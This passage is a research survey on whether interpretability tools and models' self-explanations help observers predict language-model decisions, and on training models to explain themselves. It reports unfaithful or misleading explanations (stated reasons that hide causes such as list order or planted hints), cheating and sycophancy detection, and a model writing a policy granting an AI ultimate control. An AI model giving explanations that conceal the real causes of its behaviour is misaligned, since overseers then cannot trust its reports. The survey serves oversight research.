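### What the descriptions left out

The tools did affect the observers' predictions. Depending on the tool and the type of question, Opus 4.8 changed 8% to 16% of its yes-or-no answers, usually to predict that the edit would make no difference. With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

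Two cases from earlier runs show how this happened. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The observer had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that can't. The observer correctly lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25.

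In the other case, a user asked about the goals of streamers on Twitch, a video site, without naming one. Gemma looked up "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were full of references to famous streamers. The observer who read them concluded that Gemma chose the name because xQc is famous, and that changing the default would not matter. In fact, changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc". The observer with only the transcript predicted this correctly, having noticed where the name appeared.

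The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. The observer received a statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. A search through the descriptions of every token found such statements for just 1.2% of the edits.

Weaker hints were common, but the transcript already contained most of what they revealed. A judge found hints of the right connection for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that did not. The hints alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the observer with the transcript. Adding the hints to the observer's prediction raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

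### Comparing the two studies

The difference between planted and natural behaviours cannot explain all the results. Sparse autoencoders failed in both studies, although one used rules with one to four causes and the other used whatever caused a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations. In both, the autoencoders' labels showed what the text was about but gave little indication of which parts affected the output.

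Gradients may have an advantage because they estimate what a small change to the input would do, which is roughly what an observer must predict to answer a counterfactual question. An activation is a state the network reaches while processing the actual input, so a description of it need not include what would have happened with a different input. Zhong and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, so these two studies don't show whether gradients would help with natural behaviours.

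They may help less in conversations. The planted rules depended on a few named facts, so adding up token scores gave exactly the quantities the observer needed. In a conversation, the cause of a decision may be a tone, an instruction spread over several sentences or a misunderstanding, and a list of important words might not identify it. Integrated gradients did not help in Mills and colleagues' test, where the inputs were short scenarios in prose. The effects of small changes to embeddings may also poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole phrase.

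Zhong and colleagues also did not test activation oracles or NLAs, which might have done better on planted rules than the older tools. Neither study measured whether tools help people predict a model, or whether several tools together would do better than one. Neither tested changing activations and watching the effect, which researchers often do to confirm a suspected cause. The largest target model, with 27 billion parameters, was far smaller than today's leading models. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded behaviours that occurred less than 30% of the time, although rare behaviours may matter most to an auditor.

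Even so, their result is more relevant to everyday use, because the behaviours were varied and the observers were strong. Zhong and colleagues knew the true rule and could check whether the tool had found it, so their result is better evidence about why a tool works.

### Are the causes in the activations at all?

Karvonen and colleagues' result could mean that activations contain the cause of a behaviour but the tools fail to report it, in which case better tools could solve the problem. If activations do not contain the cause, researchers will need methods that examine the weights or follow the computation from one step to the next.

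In an experiment reported in November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. When the model answered this last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading square to find out whether it had caused the mistake or the model would have made it anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 had to tell these cases apart using the NLA's description of the activation at the last square.

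They then improved the NLA by giving it activations from many layers and from earlier in the text, and by briefly training it to make fewer false claims. Its scores rose on most of their tests, including one in which it had to reveal a secret word, but not on this one. Longer training did not help either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint, and cite Karvonen and colleagues' result in support. Another possibility is that activations do carry this information but it does not help the reconstructor, in which case training would not reward the verbalizer for including it. On some of their other tests, longer training improved the reconstructions but made the descriptions less informative.

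The same study found that an NLA can reveal facts that a model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an English essay's writer from the NLA's descriptions than from the essay itself. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so the descriptions had less to add. A tool that helps a weak observer may therefore be redundant when a stronger model can read the same transcript.

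*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested activation oracles on a related task, detecting misbehaviour such as sycophancy and cheating on programming tasks. The oracles had an average AUROC of 0.796, below the 0.828 of an outside model that only read the transcripts. A version of the target model trained to answer questions about its own behaviour did best, with 0.907. This suggests that the target's computation may contain useful information that the oracles miss. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study mainly compared the trained target with two other models trained on the same data, which scored 0.684 and 0.647. Both did worse than the transcript-only model, which did not have this training, so they may not show how well a well-trained outside model would do.

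Even an accurate description of an activation may be wrong about its role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses descriptions of a model as believing that it is being tested. Researchers can check that the activation changes between test prompts and ordinary ones, but it would change in the same way if it represented only the artificial style of the test prompts. Someone who relied on the description might wrongly expect the model to behave differently after learning that the test was over.

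Changing activations can provide more direct evidence of causes. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how models judge moral dilemmas when the user suggests that the person telling the story is in the wrong. Only 4 of 500 Gemma responses explicitly mentioned the suggestion. They trained a small network to alter the activations so that the model behaved as if the suggestion had been added or removed, then used integrated gradients to estimate which alterations mattered. These estimates matched the effects of removing alterations one at a time reasonably well, with a median correlation of 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model.

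Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through spaces, line breaks and punctuation. An observer choosing tokens for an NLA to describe might easily skip these tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues tested descriptions of every token, and their results suggest that choosing better would not be enough. Im and colleagues' method also needs the prompt both with and without the suggestion. It can show how a known change affects the model, but they did not test whether it helps an observer predict the effect of an untried change.

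## Do a model's own explanations improve prediction?

Asking a model to explain itself is much easier than reading its activations, and on some tasks it helps observers predict the model's decisions more. When a model classifies people or patients from a short list of facts, its explanation usually helps observers predict what it will decide in a similar case. In the one large test on odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, explanations did not help. In the cases where explanations help, those written by other models help almost as much, so the benefit is only weak evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves.

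### Eighteen models on seven datasets

The strongest positive evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 target models from five families. They used seven datasets, each with 1,000 question-counterfactual pairs, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff leaving a company, incomes, responses to a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The observers were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

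Explanations improved the five observers' average accuracy for every target model. The gains ranged from 3.8 percentage points for Qwen 3 0.6B (from 65.7% to 69.5%) to 10.8 points for Gemma 3 4B (from 70.4% to 81.2%). NSG, the net share of the observers' errors that explanations remove, ranged from 0.110 to 0.365. The table lists the models in each family from smallest to largest, or from least to most capable.

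| Family | Gain in accuracy (points) | NSG of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 3.8 to 10.3 | 0.11, 0.16, 0.24, 0.29, 0.34, 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 | 6.3 to 10.8 | 0.18, 0.37, 0.34, 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 to 10.0 | 0.33 (nano), 0.34 (mini), 0.35 (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 7.4 to 9.3 | 0.27 (Haiku), 0.34 (Sonnet), 0.28 (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 7.8 to 8.1 | 0.31 (Flash), 0.28 (Pro) |

NSG rises steadily with size in the Qwen family. In the Gemma family it jumps between the smallest model and the next, then levels off, and the commercial models show no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size matters only until a model reaches a modest level of ability. The smallest Qwen model also gave almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, so observers could predict most of its answers from a single one, regardless of the explanation. Letting models reason for longer before answering made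 little difference to NSG.

The results varied much more between datasets. Average NSG was 0.43 on the diabetes dataset but 0.06 on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −0.30. A model's average over the seven datasets can therefore be positive even if its explanations make predictions worse on one of them.

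The target models also rated their own confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low, although the high-confidence answers were no more likely to be correct. This pattern was consistent among the commercial models but not the smaller open ones. A model's stated confidence might therefore help an auditor decide which explanations to rely on when predicting its decisions.

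### Explanations that mislead every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list rates, the share of cases with such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. It was 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving, and that a car should not deliberately hit pedestrians even if they are crossing illegally. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

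The explanation clearly describes a rule that GPT-5.2 did not follow in the second case, but it is less clear that the explanation misled anyone. An observer who knew only that the car had stayed on course the first time might also have expected it to stay on course again, because swapping the sexes seems irrelevant.

The same problem affects the overall rates. The definition requires all five observers to be wrong with the explanation, but it does not exclude cases they also got wrong without it. For GPT-5.2, observers were wrong 18% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without them. The 7.7% is therefore an upper limit on how often an explanation turned five correct predictions into five wrong ones. Measuring the harm would require comparing each observer's predictions with and without the explanation, case by case, as Hase and Potts do.

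Mayne and colleagues also looked for signs that models were hiding social bias. In the income data, highly misleading cases were more common when the counterfactual changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed their race, sex or age. This is mildly reassuring, but the pattern may partly reflect which changes are hardest to predict, because the features that most often changed the models' answers on this dataset also tended to be linked to misleading explanations.

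### People became more confident than accurate

The observers in that study were all language models. Hong and Roth also tested 28 human volunteers, mostly regular users of chatbots, on GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The volunteers first predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions using only its original answer, then using its explanation as well.

Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from practice, since the explanations always came second. Still, a rise in confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on explanations.

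The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question, and less well when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to the model's next answer. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

The average gains of 31 and 15 points for language models look far larger, but those observers could skip questions, with skips counted as errors, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical comparison, the weaker observer, GPT-3.5 Turbo, improved its accuracy from 36% to 66%, while the share of questions it attempted rose from 44% to 77%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin on every question it skipped, its overall accuracy would have risen from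 about 64% to 77%, a gain of 14 points instead of 30.

That is still much larger than the volunteers' gain, so the option to skip questions does not explain the whole difference. On the questions both answered, the language model and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Gains measured with language models may therefore be weak evidence of how much an explanation helps a person.

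### Reasoning, reasons and highlighted text

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same two researchers compared several forms of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, or declined if the passage did not contain the answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

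Some explanations came from the target model, which either reasoned step by step before answering or answered first and then gave a short justification. Others came from a feature attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. The researchers turned its results into plain sentences, for example that the model mainly relied on a particular sentence in the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

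| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A rigid template that quoted the most influential sentence was far more useful for prediction than a fluent sentence that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the attribution results. Explanations that gave only single words were useless, perhaps because they lacked the context to show how the model had used those words.

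Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but part of that help came from facts it contained about the passage. One follow-up question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the target model would give a date. The target's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with that reasoning GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the target would decline to answer. A more careful reader could have noticed the mismatch from the passage alone.

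Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user helped observers more than their reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful parts of the reasoning may have been harder to find. Mayne and colleagues also asked the models for a detailed assessment and a list of the most important factors, while Hong and Roth asked for a concise justification. An explanation's content seems to matter more than whether it comes before or after the answer.

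All of these tests used short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs. Explanations helped observers predict what a model would include in news summaries, but left much more room for improvement for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. This makes sense because a model can describe a general approach to summarising that also applies to another article, whereas its advice about a different illness depends on facts that the first explanation didn't need to include.

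### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations on the same kind of unexpected behaviour they had used to test white-box tools. They asked the target model why it had behaved as it did. Observers again predicted the effects of edits to the prompt, with and without the model's answer.

The target models were Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, neither of which had special training in explaining itself. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted each model's decisions no better with its explanations than without them.

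Models' explanations often seem to miss the causes that matter in such cases. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Its reasoning gave popularity as the reason for choosing *Phineas and Ferb*, but the main cause was the programme's position in the list. The model chose it in 30 of 30 responses when it was first and in only 4 of 30 when it was last. Someone who believed the stated reason would have expected the order to make no difference.

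The two target models also did badly in a simpler test, which asked them to explain answers that a user's opinion or a planted hint had changed. Qwen3-8B's explanations attributed the answer to the user's opinion in 1% of cases and to the hint in 9%. For the larger model, the figures were 0% and 38%.

### Why the results differ

The choice of target model probably does not explain the difference, because both studies included Qwen3-8B. Mayne and colleagues found that its explanations removed 29% of observers' errors, while Karvonen and colleagues found that they removed none. The comparison is imperfect because only Mayne and colleagues let the model reason before answering.

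An explanation can add less when the observer already predicts well without it, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that their best observers predicted well from the transcript alone. But this is unlikely to have removed the benefit completely in their study, because those observers still made many mistakes. With only the transcript, Opus 4.8 was wrong about a quarter of the time on Gemma's behaviours. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79% of the time without explanations and still gained almost five points with them.

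The observers' strength does not explain the result well either. In the studies that found a benefit, weaker observers gained the most, so Gemma-3-12B should have gained something. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that weak observers may be unable to apply a mostly correct explanation to a long, messy transcript. That is possible, but the strong observers should have had less trouble.

The type of task is the most likely reason. A record in Mayne and colleagues' data has between 8 and 13 features, and the counterfactual changes one or two of them. A model that goes through the features and says which ones matter will usually cover the change. In a conversation, the cause could be any phrase, a default value or the order of a list, and the model has to pick it out. The moral dilemmas support this. They used the same observers and the same kind of baseline as the other datasets, but explanations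 barely helped. Mayne and colleagues also tried questions about social stereotypes, where NSG was only 0.09 for Qwen3-32B and 0.03 for Gemma-3-27B.

Karvonen and colleagues also selected behaviours because they were unexpected. A model's account of itself is likely to resemble what a sensible reader would already assume, and in these cases that assumption tends to be wrong. Self-explanations might therefore do better on a random sample of conversations, but the unexpected cases are usually the ones that matter to an auditor.

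### Does the benefit come from self-knowledge?

An explanation can help observers without containing privileged information about the target model. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same question. They used only the best models in each family. The table shows the NSG with the models' own explanations and with the replacements.

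| Target models | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

Models' own explanations improved prediction more than the substitutes did in every family, and the differences were statistically significant. But the substitutes provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, and the advantage in accuracy was only about half a percentage point to just over one point.

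The advantage can be large in individual cases. In the case of the new sales employee, all five observers predicted both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly when they saw each model's own explanation. When the researchers swapped the two explanations, all five were wrong about both models.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* supports the same conclusion. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Those models' own reasoning improved predictions by 18.4 and 22.3 points, an average of 20.3, so Llama's was about 90% as useful. Most of the improvement came from information about the passage and the questions, and only a small part came from information specific to the model.

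Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge and conclude that explanations contain information an observer could not derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but their experiment does not establish this. The outside models were explaining their own answers and had no information about the target except that it had given the same answer. An outsider who had studied fifty of the target's decisions might have noticed, for example, that it always gives a lot of weight to how long someone has been in a job. The advantage could also arise without introspection. Models sometimes wrote the explanation before the answer, so the explanation could have influenced the answer. A model may also tend to bring up the same considerations in similar cases.

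Karvonen and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the outsider had as much evidence about the target as the target itself. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples of how edits to prompts had or had not changed Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on examples of Llama's behaviour. If a model had privileged information about itself, it should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could. The outsider did just as well as the target in both cases.

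Karvonen and colleagues cite a study by Belinda Li and colleagues that did find such an advantage. It used the same two models, and each was better at predicting how hints affected its own answers. Binder and colleagues had found no advantage in experiments with hints, using GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results conflict. The effect may be fragile, or their own data may have been too varied. Before any private information becomes useful, a model might have to learn the target's general habits, which an outsider can learn equally well. With a single type of hint there is less to learn, so an advantage could appear sooner.

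### Privileged access and introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that several well-known demonstrations of self-knowledge have simpler explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. First, the model's report must depend on something in its internal state that cannot be worked out from the input, which they call privileged access. Second, the model must represent that state *as* a state of its own, instead of just being affected by it.

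Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who had sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could often assign new sentences to the right group, which looked like awareness of its own activations. But a simple classifier did at least as well when given only the embeddings of the words, before the network had processed them. When Singh and colleagues instead defined the groups by an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common group.

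In a second experiment, Lindsey had shown that Claude models could sometimes detect when researchers had added a concept to their activations. The input could not have revealed this, so the first condition was met. Singh and colleagues ran a version of the experiment on four open models and added cases in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in those cases too, even when the instructions explained the difference. They seem to have detected something unusual without identifying it as a change to their activations.

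Neither experiment involved models explaining a decision, so these results do not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues. The second condition is also stricter than necessary for a prediction test. Singh and colleagues note that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a measurement crossed a threshold, without meaningfully representing its own state. This program would not meet their definition of introspection, but its message could still help someone predict what the model does next.

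The first condition matters for prediction, though it has to cover the whole transcript as well as the current input. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, but it measured trained models' yes-or-no predictions, not explanations.

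## Can models be trained to give explanations that predict them?

Researchers can train a model to report that a planted hint changed its answer, and observers then predict its decisions much better. Training a model to explain its unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations has worked far less well.

A test score is harder to interpret when it is also used as a training reward. An ordinary test compares explanations of a fixed model, but training can change the model's behaviour as well as its explanations. The score may rise because the explanations have become more accurate, because the behaviour has become easier to predict, or because the explanations have adapted to a particular observer or type of question.

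### Rewarding reasoning that helps an observer

Hase and Potts train a model to write reasoning from which an observer can predict its answer to a related question. They call the method Counterfactual Simulation Training (CST). With planted cues, it works like this:

1. **Make pairs of inputs.** As in other hint experiments, each question appears with a planted cue and, as its counterfactual, without it. The researchers use six kinds of cue for training and keep six others for testing.
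2. **Sample.** The target model reasons about both versions and answers them.
3. **Score the reasoning.** An observer reads the model's reasoning and answer to the question with the cue, then predicts its answer without the cue. It also makes a prediction without seeing the reasoning.
4. **Rewrite failures.** If the observer is wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning to be open about the cue's influence. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the observer predicts correctly.
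5. **Train on good and bad examples.** The model learns to produce the reasoning that worked and to avoid the reasoning that failed.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. For each pair of good and bad examples, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p(good) and p(bad) are the probabilities that the model would write the good and bad versions. The loss falls as the good version becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. R is a weight. Hase and Potts set it to 5 when the reasoning changed a wrong prediction to a right one or the reverse, so these cases count most.

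Rewriting gives the model something to learn from even when it never writes good reasoning by itself. If 80% of its reasoning already works and the rewriter fixes 90% of the rest, 98% of the training questions have a good example. Reinforcement learning without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach a score that CST reached in two. It also lengthened the reasoning from 137 to 187 words on average, while CST barely changed the length.

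CST does not penalise the model for following a cue. One question asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the prompt marked "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b just stated that this was the correct answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would only double, noted that the comment marked a different answer, and chose that answer anyway. Its answer was still wrong, but the observer could now predict that the model would answer correctly without the comment.

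On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, training raised the observer's G-mean by 35 points. On four other datasets, the gains ranged from 31 to 48 points. On one of these, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the observer's recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms in less than 3% of unaffected cases. Observers who did not see the reasoning did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning and not from a change in the answers. The improvement also carried over to the six unseen cues. Describing the test in the instructions to another model, Qwen3-235B, raised the G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

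### Where the gains stop

CST's gains were much smaller when the counterfactuals were varied questions written by a language model, rather than original questions with a cue removed. For example, one original question asked whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking, and the counterfactual put him on a mountain trail. CST raised the observer's accuracy on such questions by about two points. On two of the four datasets, observers who didn't see the reasoning also improved, so the improvement there came from changes in the model's answers. On MMLU, accuracy did not improve.

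Another experiment suggests a reason. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the counterfactual, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a cue it had not been shown. The model had to guess which cue to discuss, and a remark about hidden comments did not help if the counterfactual quoted a professor. When counterfactuals vary, the model may likewise be unable to predict which part of its reasoning the observer will need. Training on cues also did not carry over to the more general questions, nor did training on those questions carry over to cues.

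CST worked poorly for cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's G-mean on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. The researchers had trained the model on the same four opposing cues that they used in the test, so a failure to transfer from one kind of cue to the other cannot alone explain the small gain. The model learned the training questions perfectly but did not apply this learning to new ones. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' difficulties with negation may be responsible.

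### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

If a model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies with it, training can correct either the statement or the behaviour. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They ask a model how it behaves and separately give it a relevant task, so it cannot see either response while producing the other. A scoring function then measures how well the explanation and the behaviour agree.

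In explanation training, the model writes several explanations, and those that best match a fixed example of its behaviour become more likely. Behaviour training instead compares several responses with a fixed explanation. Mixed training does both.

The researchers first tested explanation training on a problem with an exact score. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to write out imaginary flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state the probability. They then used *Self-CTRL* on 40 of the others, with this reward for stating probability p after the model had written h heads and t tails:

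reward = (h × log p + t × log(1 − p)) ÷ (h + t)

Suppose the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails. With natural logarithms, the average reward per flip is −0.61 if the model states a 0.7 probability of heads, −0.69 if it states 0.5, and −0.76 if it states 0.9. The reward is highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads in the model's own flips, and nobody has to supply the true probability.

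For the ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin. A model trained directly on the true probabilities of the 40 training coins scored 0.62.

In the second test, which was about refusals, Llama wrote rules for how it handles ten kinds of request, such as those involving privacy or hate speech. Eight copies of Llama, instructed to follow conflicting ethical theories, judged whether each response complied with the rule, and their judgments determined the reward. Pres and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the observer. It predicted Llama's decisions on 400 borderline requests with and without the rules. It also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules, and the researchers checked whether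 Llama refused them.

| Training | NSG on borderline requests | Refused when the rule said so |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% |
| Mixed | 0.66 | 91% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% |

Explanation training produced the most useful rules, but they were not always informative about their subject. One user asked for a company policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. Llama's original rule for requests about AI and human control did not predict that it would write the policy. After explanation training, Llama still wrote it. The new rule was consistent with this response because it now excluded only extreme harms unrelated to the request, such as hacking credit card systems and describing suicide methods.

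The rise from 36% to 92% is hard to interpret because Gemini wrote new requests for each set of rules. When a rule prohibited instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, Gemini asked how to engineer a dangerous virus, which most chatbots would refuse to explain. The 400 borderline requests are better evidence because they did not depend on the rules. On these, Gemini's accuracy rose from 73% to about 95% (an NSG of 0.81), but much of that gain may have come from learning that Llama would comply with almost anything short of extreme harm.

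Behaviour training made Llama safer. The success rate of attacks designed to obtain harmful responses fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. Gemini's accuracy at predicting Llama's decisions without the rules also rose, from 73.0% to 78.5%. The rules remained vague, and reading them lowered Gemini's accuracy to about 72%.

### Explaining a model that keeps changing

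Training may also change the behaviour that the model is learning to explain. If the correct explanations come from experiments run before training, the model may learn to describe how it used to behave instead of how it behaves now.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly with Qwen3-8B. They asked the model what it would answer if a cue were removed, so its explanation was itself a prediction and needed no separate observer. For example, if the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, the training label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model has since stopped following the hint, it answers B either way, and the accurate explanation is now that removing the hint would not change its answer.

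When training penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, its explanations usually matched its current behaviour, even though all the training labels described its original behaviour. Where the two behaviours conflicted, the explanation matched the current one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further and its explanations matched the original behaviour better.

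Guo and colleagues considered whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The researchers also transferred activations from one question to another. With the penalty, transfers that altered the model's answer tended to alter its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This suggests that the model used some of the same internal computation for its answers and its explanations.

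The labels can come from a different model. When all the labels came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The two models' correct explanations agreed in only 53% of cases. When the researchers instead made some labels wrong at random, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70% of the labels matched the model's current behaviour. Guo and colleagues say they cannot yet fully explain when the effect occurs.

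The model's explanations also matched behaviour that it learned from other training. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions without teaching it to explain them, and it correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint in 90.5% of cases. This could reduce the work of explanation training, because researchers would not need to rerun their experiments after every change to the model. However, they trained and tested each model on only one kind of task, and the question identified the cue.

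### Training on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues used their CHIVE experiments to train models on a much wider range of causes. In one version, the model saw its own conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the edit would change its behaviour. Qwen3-8B learned from 36,824 examples produced by Claude Opus. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned from 40,368 examples it had produced by investigating itself, so its improvement could not come from copying a stronger investigator.

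Both models improved on new investigations, including conversations from a source they had not trained on. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's, which had only the transcript. The training also helped with hints, which it had not targeted. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% where it had not. The larger model remained too cautious, recognising only 11% of the influential opinions, but it had no false alarms.

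An open-ended explanation would be more useful than these predictions because it could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained both models to write the investigator's full report, including the causes of the behaviour and the experiments that supported them.

The reports were much less reliable. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never cited the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of the cases where it had not, so it had learned to mention opinions whether or not they were influential. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases respectively.

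On new investigations, the reports helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. A strong observer could work out exactly what such an explanation implied, and had more accuracy to lose because it already predicted well from the transcript. Training rewarded the models for imitating the investigator's reports rather than for helping an observer, so these results do not show what would happen if the prediction score were the reward.

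### What can go wrong when the score is the reward

Some of the expected problems have already appeared in *Self-CTRL*. Without safeguards, its models often converged on the principle "be safe" for every kind of request, which is consistent with almost any response and so doesn't help anyone predict which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues responded by asking for specific criteria, separating the kinds of request more clearly, and using judges with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree about vague rules. These measures worked much less well for Qwen3-8B. It complied with nearly everything in the training data, so vague and specific rules earned similar rewards. The researchers recommend including enough requests that the model refuses and enough that it complies with.

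Training can also simplify behaviour. A model that refuses every request and reports doing so is perfectly predictable, so Pres and colleagues penalised refusals that the stated rule did not require and added ordinary instruction training. Refusals of harmless requests still increased. They also worried that training might discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. This remains untested, because they found little change in general knowledge but measuring that does not test for such strategies.

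CST can have the side effect of making a model follow cues more often. The model's reasoning can correct an observer only when the observer would otherwise be wrong, usually because a cue has changed the model's answer. Giving these cases extra weight therefore also rewards the model for being influenced by cues. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could make models follow cues more often, and chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in the larger models. They also trained the model on its own answers to questions without cues, to keep those answers stable.

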